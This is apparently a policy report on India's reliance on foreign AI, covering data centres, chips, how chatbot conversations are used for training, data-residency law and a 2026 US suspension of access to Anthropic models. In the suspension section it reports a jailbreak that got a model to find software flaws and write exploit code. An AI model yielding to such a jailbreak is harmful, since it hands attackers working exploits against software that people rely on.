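If Reliance spent everything it has promised, it would invest more than the three American companies combined. It may well not, because companies often scale back or delay plans they have announced. Much of the money would also go abroad to pay for chips. Still, data centres are the layer India is best placed to supply for itself, because it has land, construction companies and engineers, and a data centre takes perhaps two or three years to build.

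### What does the tax holiday do?

The Indian government also wants foreign companies to build data centres in India. In its budget of 1 February 2026, it announced a tax holiday until 2047 for foreign companies that use Indian data centres to provide cloud services to customers worldwide.

The tax holiday lets foreign cloud companies use Indian data centres for 21 years without the risk that India will tax their profits from customers abroad. A country can usually tax a foreign company on the profits it makes through a fixed place of business there. Without the holiday, if an American company served customers in Germany or Japan from machines in Mumbai, the Indian tax authorities might argue that the machines were such a place and claim a share of the profits. The company could avoid that risk by putting the machines in another country.

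In the budget speech, the finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, set the condition that a foreign company must serve its Indian customers through a reseller in India, which lets India tax the reseller's profit. She also proposed that when a foreign company rents a data centre from its own Indian subsidiary, the tax authorities would accept a price equal to the subsidiary's costs plus 15 per cent. A subsidiary that spent Rs 100 crore on running the site would charge Rs 115 crore and pay tax on the Rs 15 crore of profit.

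India gains construction work, jobs and some tax revenue from the tax holiday. It also gains a little leverage, because a company that serves customers across Asia from Visakhapatnam has a reason to stay on good terms with the Indian government. But the holiday puts Indian cloud providers at a disadvantage, which is odd for a government that also promotes sovereign AI. It applies only to foreign companies, so an Indian firm that sells the same service to the same customer in Japan pays tax as usual.

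### Why a data centre in India doesn't give India control

Under an agreement with the Tata Group, OpenAI will be the first customer of HyperVault, the data-centre business of Tata's software company TCS. It will start with 100 megawatts of capacity and may later expand to a gigawatt. Rai describes the agreement's aims as data residency, security and long-term domestic capacity.

The building will be in India, an Indian company will run it, and customers' questions may never leave the country. Similar arrangements already exist. Customers can use OpenAI's models through Amazon's cloud and have their requests processed in India, according to *OpenAI：印度反超美国，成 ChatGPT 最大消费者市场* (杨, 2026).

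But OpenAI decides which model runs on the machines, what it will refuse to do, what it costs and when a new version replaces it. Nvidia supplies the chips and much of the software that makes them work. OpenAI must also obey American law, including any limits on exports, wherever its servers are. The Indian government could order the data centre to close, but not to keep running ChatGPT after OpenAI had withdrawn it. Even if officials seized the servers, they would presumably find the model encrypted, and they would have no updates and no engineers who knew the system.

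Local data centres still help. Indian courts have jurisdiction over the operator, the power supply and the equipment, and an Indian company learns to run AI computing at scale. If OpenAI left, Tata could rent the same halls to another company, such as one that runs an Indian or open-weight model. So a data centre in India makes a foreign model easier to replace, provided that the chips stay.

### Where do the chips come from?

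India makes none of the advanced chips that train and run large models. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them, and TSMC manufactures them, mainly in Taiwan. Suri notes that this concentration and the risk of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan had made access to chips a top priority for many governments by 2024.

Like everyone else, Sarvam depends on Nvidia, and Raghavan cannot replace it as the supplier for the Indian models he hopes to build. Sarvam has access to about 2,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and wants 10,000. Nvidia also invested $75 million in the company this year.

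India's most ambitious chip factory will not soon change this. The Tata Group is building it at Dholera, in Gujarat, with technology from Taiwan's Powerchip, and it will make chips at 28 nanometres and larger. The number labels a generation of manufacturing technology, and a smaller number means more circuitry fits on a chip. TSMC reached 28 nanometres in 2011 and makes Blackwell chips with a 4-nanometre process. Chips from Dholera could go into cars and household appliances, but they would be too slow and power-hungry to be practical for training a large model. Most of the other projects in the government's semiconductor programme package and test chips made by others.

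TSMC, the best in the world at this work, took about ten years to get from 28 nanometres to the generation it uses for Blackwell. It used the most advanced machines available, which come from a handful of companies in the Netherlands, Japan and the United States. India would need those machines too, so even with its own factory it would still depend on foreign equipment. But chips already in India usually keep working for several years if new supplies stop, whereas a foreign company can cut off access to a model in a day.

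### How dependent is India at each layer?

The grades below combine how much of a layer comes from abroad with how hard it would be to replace. The times are rough estimates of how long it would take to get a working substitute, which may be worse than the original. For every layer except chips, the estimates are based on India still being able to buy chips abroad.

| Layer | Main suppliers | India's part | Dependence | Time to replace |
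|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer chatbots | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic | Small in apps; larger in voice services for government and business | Moderate: heavy use, but easy to leave | Days for one person; months or more for the whole country, because Indian services would need more computing power |
| Business and coding tools | Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic | IT firms adapt and resell foreign tools | High | Weeks to change supplier; a year or more to do without the leading foreign tools |
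| Models | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic; foreign open-weight developers | Sarvam's models and a few others | High | Months for routine work, using open-weight models; many years to match the best |
| Data centres and cloud | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | Large and growing, through Tata, Reliance and others | Moderate | Two to three years to build a data centre; often a year or more to move a large company's systems |
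| Chips | Nvidia, with TSMC as manufacturer | None in advanced AI chips | Almost total | Ten years or more, and still with foreign machinery |

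## Do Indians' conversations with chatbots train foreign models?

Indians' conversations with chatbots often do train foreign models. OpenAI and Google may train their models on chats from personal accounts unless the user switches this off, and Anthropic may do so if the user agrees. None of the three trains on what customers send through its paid business services unless the customer allows it. So Raghavan's claim that a query leaves India and trains a model abroad is plausible for most people who use a chatbot on their phone, but not for a bank that pays for a business service. His further claim that this training attracts more users and widens the gap is harder to support.

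### What happens to a message

Suppose someone in Pune asks ChatGPT about a land record, using a free account.

1. The app encrypts the question and sends it to OpenAI's servers, which decrypt it. OpenAI does not promise personal users that those servers will be in India.
2. The model processes the question, along with earlier messages in the chat, and produces a reply, without learning anything from it.
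3. OpenAI saves the conversation. OpenAI stores personal users' content on its own and its suppliers' systems "in the US and around the world". If the user deletes a chat, OpenAI removes it within 30 days, unless it has to keep the chat for legal or security reasons or has already separated it from the account.
4. Software checks for abuse, and a person may read the chat. OpenAI allows a limited number of staff and contractors to do this to investigate abuse, help the user, handle legal matters or improve its models. Opting out of training rules out only the last of these reasons.
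5. Later, OpenAI may add the conversation to the training data for a new model. The company says in OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* that it first takes steps to reduce the personal information in the data.

OpenAI does not publish the share of chats that reach the fifth step, and it may be small. Training also does not depend on where a chat is stored. A company could keep a chat in Mumbai and still use it to train a model in Texas.

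### What each company allows

The table summarises the companies' policies, mainly from their own help pages, including Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. The row on Google's API relies on ConductAtlas' *Gemini API Terms of Service*, a machine-written summary of the terms.

| Service | Training by default? | How to change it | How long the company keeps chats |
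|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, personal | Yes | In Data Controls, turn off "Improve the model for everyone" | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days |
| ChatGPT Business, Enterprise and Edu; OpenAI API | No | The organisation can opt in | API: usually up to 30 days, in logs for detecting abuse |
| Gemini, personal | Yes, except for voice and video recordings | Turn off "Keep activity" | 18 months; 72 hours if the setting is off; up to 3 years if a reviewer has read them |
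| Gemini API | Free tier: yes. Paid tier: no | Use the paid tier | – |
| Claude, personal | The user chooses at sign-up | Privacy settings | Up to 5 years if the user allows training; otherwise until deletion, then up to 30 days |
| Claude for Work; Anthropic API | No | The organisation can opt in | API: not kept by default, but 30 days for the most capable models |

Paying for a personal account does not change the default. OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on but disable model* lists Plus and Pro, along with the free plan, as plans where training is on. The Google subscriptions that Jio gives away are also for personal use. Students' chats are excluded from training by default only if they have a ChatGPT Edu licence, which most Indian students lack.

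In August 2025, Anthropic introduced a choice for users about whether their chats could be used to train its models. The Verge reported that the pop-up for existing users had a large "Accept" button, with the training switch below it already set to "on". Many people will have pressed the button without noticing the switch, and so agreed to training without actively choosing it.

Opting out also has limits. If a ChatGPT user opts out but later gives an answer a thumbs up, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation. Google and Anthropic also make exceptions for feedback. Opting out doesn't undo past training either. Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* says that earlier chats remain in models it has already trained.

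A ChatGPT user can opt out of training and keep their chat history, but a user of Google's Gemini who opts out by turning off "Keep activity" will no longer see new chats in theirs. Even then, Google may anonymise chats and use the data to improve its services. None of the companies publishes how many Indians opt out, but the number is probably low, since opting out takes several taps and most people rarely change their settings.

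### Can the data stay in India?

Some of these conversations can train foreign models. Data residency means that a company stores a customer's data in a chosen country and sometimes processes it there too. Storage and processing can happen in different countries, though they are easy to confuse. A hospital might keep its records in Chennai but send each question about them to a model running in Virginia.

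| Service | Who can use it | Stored in India? | Processed in India? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude accounts | Anyone | No guarantee | No guarantee |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | Eligible new customers | Yes | No guarantee |
| OpenAI API | Customers OpenAI approves | Yes | GPT-6 Luna only, since November 2026 |
| OpenAI models on Amazon Bedrock | Amazon's cloud customers | If the customer arranges it | Yes, for GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna |
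| Claude on Amazon Bedrock | Amazon's cloud customers | If the customer arranges it | Yes |

OpenAI began offering data storage in India in May 2025. Its *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT* lists only Europe, the United States and the United Arab Emirates as places where ChatGPT customers can require local processing.

Amazon was quicker. Since August 2026, Bedrock, its service for renting other companies' models, has kept requests to the two OpenAI models within its Mumbai and Hyderabad data centres, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports OpenAI models in India* (2026). Business Standard's *From data localisation to AI localisation* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for Anthropic's Claude.

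OpenAI followed with its own service on 12 November, five days before Raghavan's Bengaluru speech. Business Standard's *OpenAI to process API data, run AI inference locally for Indian companies* (2026) reports that financial technology companies are likely to benefit, because India's central bank has rules on keeping data in the country. According to Makhana Mornings' *OpenAI’s India inference option changes one part of the enterprise AI decision* (2026), customers need OpenAI's approval and an arrangement that OpenAI will keep none of their content. The service does not cover account details or anything customers send to outside services. OpenAI also charges 10 per cent more for API requests with data residency on its recent models.

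The people whose chats are most likely to train a foreign model are also the ones who can't keep them in India. A bank can have its chats excluded from training and stored in India. A farmer with a free account gets neither protection by default and can get only the first, by changing a setting.

### Can American authorities get data stored in India?

The CLOUD Act, which the US Congress passed in 2018, requires communications and cloud companies under American jurisdiction to hand over data in their "possession, custody, or control" when they receive a valid legal order, even if the data is abroad. It almost certainly applies to chatbot providers, so an American company could be ordered to hand over Indians' conversations that it controls, even if they are stored in India.

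If American prosecutors wanted a conversation stored on a server in Mumbai, they would normally have to convince an American judge that it probably contained evidence of a crime. The judge could then issue a warrant to the company in California, whose staff could retrieve the conversation remotely without an Indian court's approval.

The company could object that handing over the data would break Indian law. But the CLOUD Act's procedure for such objections covers only countries that have signed an agreement with the United States. Britain and Australia have signed one, but India has not, so the company would have to rely on the older and less certain principle that courts should respect other countries' laws.

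American courts have already affected what happens to Indians' chats. In May 2025, in a copyright case brought by the New York Times, a judge ordered OpenAI to preserve conversations it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered personal accounts, so an Indian user who deleted a chat that summer could not be sure it was gone. It exempted Enterprise and Edu accounts, as well as API customers whose content OpenAI did not keep. OpenAI's obligation to keep new chats ended that September.

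A promise not to keep conversations protects an Indian business worried about American courts better than a promise to store them in Mumbai, because a company can't hand over what it hasn't kept. But promises not to keep conversations have exceptions too. Anthropic's *API and data retention* explains that the company may keep content for up to two years if its safety systems flag it, and that its most capable models normally require 30 days' storage.

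### What does Indian law require?

India has no general rule that personal data must stay in the country, but some industries have their own. Since 2018 the Reserve Bank has required payment companies to store payment data only in India, although they may process it abroad if they delete the foreign copy within a day.

The main privacy law is the Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023. It applies to foreign companies that offer services to people in India, so it covers ChatGPT wherever OpenAI's servers are. The government published the detailed rules in November 2025 and set three start dates:

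| Start date | What begins |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | The Data Protection Board, which will investigate breaches and impose fines |
| November 2026 | Registration of "consent managers", companies through which people can give and withdraw permission |
| May 2027 | The main duties on notice, consent, security and deletion, and the powers over transfers abroad |

On that timetable, the parts that matter most for chatbots are not yet in force.

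When they are, the default settings in ChatGPT and Gemini may be hard to defend. The Act requires consent to be specific, informed and given through a clear action. Someone who has never opened the settings menu has arguably not agreed to training. In Europe, Google justifies using chats to improve its models partly by its "legitimate interests", a legal ground that doesn't depend on consent. The Indian Act has no general equivalent.

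The companies could argue that users agreed when they signed up. They might also rely on an exemption for research and statistics, though training a commercial product probably would not qualify. If those arguments failed, the companies would have to ask Indian users directly, and some would refuse.

The Act lets companies send personal data to any country unless the government restricts transfers to it. Under the rules, the government can also require "significant data fiduciaries", which it designates based on the volume or sensitivity of the data they hold, to keep certain kinds of personal data in India. It can also set conditions on giving Indians' data to a foreign state. If those conditions restricted what companies could hand over under American warrants, a company could be unable to obey both countries' laws.

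But this is a privacy law, and Raghavan's complaint is mainly economic. If every ChatGPT user in India knowingly agreed to training, that would satisfy the Act's consent rules, but India would still be "exporting data". The Act also covers only information about identifiable people, so a company could probably train on a million questions about crop disease if it removed everything personal from them.

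The transfer powers could help Raghavan more. From May 2027 the government could threaten to stop personal chats from leaving India. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic might then have to process them locally, as some of their business services already do, or risk losing one of their largest markets. The measure would be blunt and Washington might retaliate, but having that option gives India some say over the terms on which its data leaves.

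### How much data do Indians supply?

A rough estimate for ChatGPT needs three figures. OpenAI counted at least 100 million weekly users in India in February 2026. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) found that 700 million people worldwide were sending 18 billion messages a week, or about 26 each. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng et al., 2023) collected a million conversations from a public website for trying out chatbots, in which the average prompt was about 70 tokens long.

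100 million users × 26 messages × 52 weeks × 70 tokens ≈ 9.5 trillion tokens a year

The Chinese company Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), so a year of Indian messages would equal about a quarter of that. The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three in either direction. India has more users now than in February, but they may send fewer messages than the average user worldwide, and visitors to a test website may write differently from people asking about a land record.

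The amount of useful text is much smaller, because some users have opted out and many messages are greetings, repeated questions or pasted homework, most of which a developer would discard. If OpenAI kept one message in a hundred, an illustrative figure, it would have about 95 billion tokens, or 0.3 per cent of the Qwen3 total. The replies are several times longer than the questions, but they contain less that is new to the model because it wrote them.

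### Why a small amount of data can still matter

Developers train a large model in two main stages. In pre-training, it learns from trillions of tokens of general text. In post-training, developers use a much smaller set of examples and ratings to teach it to give helpful answers. Chats are most useful in post-training, where quality matters more than volume.

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI showed this in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They paid people to write about 13,000 examples of good behaviour and to rank the model's answers to about 33,000 prompts, most of which OpenAI's customers had submitted. They used the examples and rankings to train versions of GPT-3, the company's main model at the time. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original, which had 175 billion. Today's developers use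 far more post-training data, but a few thousand real requests can still be worth more than a very large amount of ordinary text.

Indians' conversations with chatbots also contain data that is scarce elsewhere. Many people mix Hindi and English in one sentence, or type Hindi in Latin letters, which they seldom do in books or newspapers. Their questions show what they want from a chatbot, and a thumbs down shows where it failed. OpenAI clearly wants to serve this market better. Its applications chief, Vijaye Raji, said in October that it was building Hindi voices, according to Business Standard's *India is shaping how OpenAI builds products, says CTO Vijaye Raji* (2026). It isn't necessarily building them from users' recordings, since it could also hire voice actors.

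The best evidence against Raghavan's loop is Anthropic's record. Until its policy change in 2025, Anthropic generally did not train on personal users' chats, yet its models were already among the best in the world, especially at programming. A developer can evidently build a leading model without such chats. But Anthropic did change the policy, so it must have thought the chats were valuable enough to accept some bad publicity. Its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) told users that their data would help future models improve at coding, analysis and reasoning.

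The loop is therefore probably real but weak for programming and mathematics, where Indian chats add little to what the companies get from users elsewhere. It is probably stronger for Indian languages and speech, because few people outside India and its diaspora can supply that data. But if tens of thousands of good examples can make a large difference, an Indian developer can collect them too, by paying speakers or asking its own users for permission, and this would cost far less than the chips it needs to train a model.

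## Could India lose access to foreign AI?

India lost access to Claude Fable 5, one of the world's most capable AI models, for 18 days in June 2026 because of a US government order. The disruption was small, mainly because the model was three days old and older ones kept working. Another short cut-off of a new model is likely. A long one covering most foreign AI would do serious damage but is much less likely.

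### The suspension of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for finding and fixing security flaws in software.

On 12 June, at 5.21 p.m. in Washington, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence to give any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model, inside or outside the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It had no reliable way to check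 nationality, so before dawn on Saturday, Indian time, it switched both models off for everyone.

Lutnick gave no specific reason, but the laws he cited concern foreign military intelligence. Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that made Fable 5 identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

Anthropic objected the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It called the jailbreak narrow and said other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic later reported that every model it tested could produce the same exploit code, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. The company had an obvious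 interest in that result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed a letter calling the threat overstated.

All of Anthropic's other models stayed available, including Claude Opus 4.8, its best public model before Fable 5.

### Why the order could have been worse for Indians

The order covered everyone except US citizens and lawful permanent residents, so it applied to an Indian engineer on a temporary visa in California as well as one in Pune. Running the models in an Indian data centre would not have exempted Indian users.

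Indian IT firms station many engineers at American clients' offices. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned companies that foreign contractors could fall under the order even if they used the models only through a client's software. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, a client's American staff could have kept access to Fable 5 while the Indian contractors working with them lost it.

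Because Anthropic switched the models off for everyone, Indian firms did not fall behind American rivals. Next time, an AI company that has built a nationality check could keep serving its American customers and cut off only foreigners.

### What legal power did the government use?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell a single company, in confidence, that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department does not have to publish a rule or consult anyone first. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs its export-control bureau, later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

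The letter was based on two provisions, which the law firm Mayer Brown describes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other covers goods and software that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia. India is not one of those countries, but the order applied to Indians.

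The department had never before treated access to a model as an export. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had advised that using software over the internet was not an export if the technology itself was not transferred. Someone who types a question into Fable 5 receives an answer but not the model's parameters.

The government could reply that access to a model can amount to a transfer, because a rival can ask it a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a process called distillation. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay in the Harvard Law Review, finds that argument weak because people can also reverse-engineer ordinary compiled software, yet the rules don't count giving it to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

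An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to overturn the order. A successful lawsuit would probably still come too late to prevent a cut-off, since Anthropic complied with this order within hours. Congress may also give the government clearer authority. The House of Representatives has passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, as Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*.

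### How did access return?

On 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of trusted partners to use Mythos 5. Anthropic described them as US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Four days later he withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

Anthropic had committed to detect and deal with security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing current and future models, and report malicious activity. It also offered the government early access to test some future models. It trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Indian programmers therefore got back a slightly more restrictive Fable 5, on terms that an American company had settled with its own government.

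Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal.

India waited longer for Mythos 5. In early July, only the original Glasswing participants could use it, according to *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* (Gupta, 2026). Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos* reports that CERT-In, the Indian government's cybersecurity agency, has since gained access to a Mythos model for tests in an isolated environment.

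### How did India react?

Pratyush Kumar, Sarvam's chief executive, warned Indians not to confuse access with ownership and called the ban "a good instigation" for more people to recognise the need for sovereignty (Business Today, *'Don't confuse access with ownership'*, 2026). He was right that Anthropic's paying customers own nothing they can keep using after a cut-off. But a bank that rents a model from Sarvam also has only access, though its supplier answers to Indian courts.

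The Next Web's *Anthropic’s model shutdown just handed India’s sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* describes several remedies that others proposed. Mohandas Pai, a former finance chief of Infosys, called for a sovereign AI fund of Rs 50,000 crore a year, nearly five times the IndiaAI Mission's entire budget. Sridhar Vembu, founder of the software company Zoho, wanted India to use smaller and open-source models, including Chinese ones.

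Some were less alarmed. The Indian Society of Artificial Intelligence and Law called the ban "inconsequential" and "unsurprising" in its *Official Statement*. Outlook Business listed Nandan Nilekani and N. Chandrasekaran among those who still thought India should concentrate on applications. Chandrasekaran chairs the Tata Group's holding company, and the group's software firm, TCS, had a stake in the outcome. The day before the order, TCS had announced a partnership with Anthropic that would give 50,000 employees access to Claude. The Next Web described the deal as "in limbo" during the suspension, but Anthropic hired another senior executive for India in August.

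The Indian government sought a promise from Washington. After meeting American officials in late June, S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at the IT ministry, told reporters that the US had assured India it would not cut off access to technology "once it is provided", according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Assures India AI Access Won't Be Cut Off*. He also said countries need at least three or four trusted suppliers for important technologies.

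The assurance is worth something, because breaking it would embarrass Washington. But it was apparently only verbal, and it does not cover models that India has yet to receive, which at the time included Mythos 5. American officials also gave it while Fable 5, which Indians had already been using, was still switched off. Nikhil Narendran, a partner at the Indian law firm Trilegal, told Gupta that India should instead ask for the treatment allies get, or at least a transparent framework for trusted partners.

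### How much disruption was there?

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of the disruption in India. A Hindu BusinessLine report from 13 June, summarised in ChinaTechNews' *Tech experts pitch for Sovereign AI as US blocks access* (2026), found no direct impact at that point. The Next Web wrote that Indian developers and businesses had lost Claude's most advanced models overnight, but did not identify any service that had failed.

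The timing explains much of this. A bank that had been testing Fable 5 for three days was unlikely to depend on it yet, and could go back to Opus 4.8. If the order had covered every Claude model, companies would have had to move working systems to another supplier, which can take weeks even for a coding tool.

The order probably mattered more for cybersecurity. Only days before it, a few Indian organisations got access to an earlier version, Mythos Preview, according to Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model*. While the government waited for Mythos 5, it tested critical software with other models, which Krishnan described as 60 to 70 per cent as capable. He did not explain how he arrived at that figure, but a weaker model could well miss flaws that an attacker with a stronger one would find.

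### Microsoft and Nayara Energy

The Indian company Nayara Energy had already lost a foreign digital service in July 2025, without any order from Washington. Nayara owns a refinery in Gujarat with about 8 per cent of India's refining capacity. The Russian oil company Rosneft holds 49 per cent of Nayara, and the European Union placed it under sanctions on 18 July.

A few days later Microsoft suspended its services to the company. Employees lost their email and Teams, Microsoft's program for meetings and messages. Nayara said it could no longer reach its own data, even though it had paid for its licences. It moved its email to an Indian provider, Rediff, and sued Microsoft in the Delhi High Court. Microsoft restored the services within days of the lawsuit.

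The case involved office software, but the same thing could happen with an AI assistant. India does not recognise the European sanctions, and Microsoft is an American company, but Microsoft does a lot of business in Europe and so had a reason to follow European rules in Gujarat. An Indian company can therefore lose a service because of a law that neither India nor the supplier's home country made.

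Nayara also had a remedy that Fable 5's users in India lacked. Its complaint was against Microsoft, and an Indian judge could put pressure on Microsoft because it has offices and customers in India. No Indian court could have ordered the US Commerce Department to withdraw Lutnick's letter.

### US limits on AI chips

The United States can also restrict the chips that India needs to run its own models. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which limited how many advanced AI chips most countries could buy. The rule exempted close allies but placed India in a restricted tier, as Just Security's *U.S. Export Control Unpredictability Is Testing the Limits of U.S.-India Tech Cooperation* explains.

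The basic limit was about 50,000 advanced GPUs per country over three years, roughly what one 100-megawatt data centre can hold. Orders of fewer than about 1,700 GPUs did not count towards it, according to Axios' *Biden administration unveils global AI export controls aimed at China* (2025). American cloud companies could build data centres around the world under a single authorisation, so the limit would probably have constrained Indian-owned data centres more than American-owned ones in India.

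The limit never affected India because the Trump administration announced in May 2025, just before companies had to comply, that it was withdrawing the rule. But officials then reviewed licences case by case, without published criteria, and Just Security reports that approvals began to take months instead of weeks.

A new rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and three groups of countries that include China and Russia. The law firm Morrison Foerster summarises it in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). India is not among these countries, so most Indian companies should be able to buy Nvidia's chips without a licence.

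One part of the rule can still affect Indian data centres. An operator in any country needs a licence for the chips it uses if it rents significant computing power to companies that are headquartered in China or have a Chinese parent company.

The US government could also add India to its list if smugglers began sending large numbers of chips to China through India. It chose the five countries on the list because it saw a higher than normal risk that chips sent there would end up somewhere unauthorised. It included Singapore even though Singapore is a close American partner.

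### How likely is each way of losing access?

India could lose access through a government order, a company's decision, a price rise, or a laboratory's choice to keep its strongest models for itself. The table gives rough judgements for the next three years.

| Cause | Short or partial loss | Long and general loss | What India would lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government order | Likely | Unlikely | New models first; in the worst case, the tools its IT exporters use |
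| Company's decision | Likely, for individual customers or models | Very unlikely | Usually one organisation's service, or early access to a model |
| Price rise | Likely for the best models | Unlikely for basic chatbots | Use by people and small firms that can't pay; some of the IT firms' profit |
| Models kept internal | Already happens before release | Possible | The strongest models, along with almost everyone else |

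**Government orders.** Besides the June case, the US government asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at first, DW reported. By August, Amazon was offering two versions of GPT-5.6 from data centres in India. Both cases delayed access to a new model by weeks or months, and more such delays are the most likely way India would lose access.

The US government would have a motive for a longer cut-off only if relations with India became far worse. It put tariffs of 50 per cent on Indian goods in 2025, but there is no public evidence that it threatened India's access to AI during that dispute. Jaspreet Bindra, co-founder of the consultancy AI&Beyond, warned in Gupta's article that case-by-case approval could turn access into a bargaining tool. Even without a cut-off, the threat of one might be enough to win a trade concession.

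**Company decisions.** Foreign companies' restrictions have affected Indian firms besides Nayara. In April 2026 Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos model because it considered the model too dangerous for general use. Three Indian financial technology firms, Razorpay, Pine Labs and the owner of the payments app Paytm, pressed Anthropic for access, according to Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026). They wanted to find flaws in their own systems before attackers did. Companies have strong reasons to keep most paying customers, so decisions like these are unlikely to affect the whole country at once.

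**Price rises.** When Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic included it in its main subscriptions for only a week, then charged for it through usage credits. Around the same time it launched Claude Sonnet 5 with cheaper options, as Baran (2026) reports in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. If that pattern continues, Indians will keep getting better AI at low prices, but the best AI will become harder to afford. A student could manage with the cheaper model, but an IT firm might lose contracts if its American rivals paid for the better one.

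**Internal models.** Axios reported in November 2026 that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. A staff debate is weak evidence of what the companies will do, and both would lose a lot of revenue by withholding their models. But Anthropic has already held back Mythos on safety grounds.

India would lose this access along with nearly every other country, though its IT industry might suffer more than most. A laboratory with a far better coding model could sell finished software instead of the model, and compete with firms such as TCS. Building a national model would not help much, because it would be even further behind the laboratories' internal models than behind their public ones.

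### Would cutting India off cost the supplier too much?

The main argument against worrying about access is that India is too large a market to lose. OpenAI has more weekly users there than in any other country, and India is Anthropic's second-largest market by consumption, according to industry estimates. A company that cut India off would lose revenue now and probably more later, since users and developers would move to a competitor.

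In June, Anthropic's behaviour fit that argument. It opposed the order, apologised to customers and worked to restore access. But the Commerce Department made the decision, and it does not lose money when Anthropic loses customers. The department accepted a shutdown for Americans too, so concern for the Indian market was unlikely to stop it. India's share of Anthropic's customer base is also smaller than its ranking suggests. It was 5.8 per cent in 2025, according to Aishwarya Lakshmi T (2026), in *Explained*.

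The loss of customers to Chinese models may have helped to shorten the suspension. The AI start-up Lindy moved all its Claude traffic to the Chinese company DeepSeek, and Chinese models took the top four places on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Customers who leave may not return quickly, because a business has to repeat its testing when it changes models. Members of Congress also raised questions about American competitiveness in a letter to the department on 18 June, published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026). Lutnick attributed the reversal to Anthropic's commitments and a new assessment of the risk, so it is unclear how much the loss of customers influenced him.

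India's own market power achieved less. Its officials obtained an assurance, but the first exemptions went to American organisations, and Indians got Fable 5 back on the same day as everyone else. A cut-off aimed only at India would test the argument better, because American companies would lose Indian customers to Chinese suppliers or to open-weight models running on Indian machines. The threat of losing those customers would give the companies a reason to lobby Washington on India's behalf, and that threat becomes more credible as India's alternatives improve.

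## How well do foreign models handle Indian languages?

The best foreign models handle written Hindi almost as well as English on simple tasks, but do worse in smaller languages and in speech. Quality also varies widely between companies. In Urdu phone conversations, Google's Gemini 3 Pro makes about 7 errors per 100 words, while an OpenAI system makes about 40. Raghavan's argument that AI for India must be native to Indian languages is therefore strong for Maithili phone calls but much weaker for written Hindi.

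### What do Indian users need?

India's constitution lists 22 scheduled languages, and Business Standard puts the number of dialects at 6,000. About 10 per cent of Indians speak English and 43.6 per cent speak Hindi, according to Telangana Today. The Hindi figure matches the 2011 census, which counted Bhojpuri and Chhattisgarhi speakers as Hindi speakers. A model can handle the Hindi used in news bulletins well and still perform poorly in Bhojpuri and Chhattisgarhi.

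The scheduled languages use about a dozen scripts, and some, such as Kashmiri, use more than one. People also mix languages within a sentence, so one word can have several correct spellings. Josh Talks' *Building Voice of India* (2026) gives the example of a Hindi speaker who says "doctor", which a transcriber could correctly write in Latin or Devanagari letters.

Raghavan's figure that almost 57 per cent of people prefer AI in their own language probably comes from a survey about online content. The Internet in India report for 2024, by the industry association IAMAI and the research firm Kantar, found that 57 per cent of urban internet users preferred content in regional languages. If that is his source, the figure doesn't measure demand for AI and leaves out rural India, where the preference is probably stronger.

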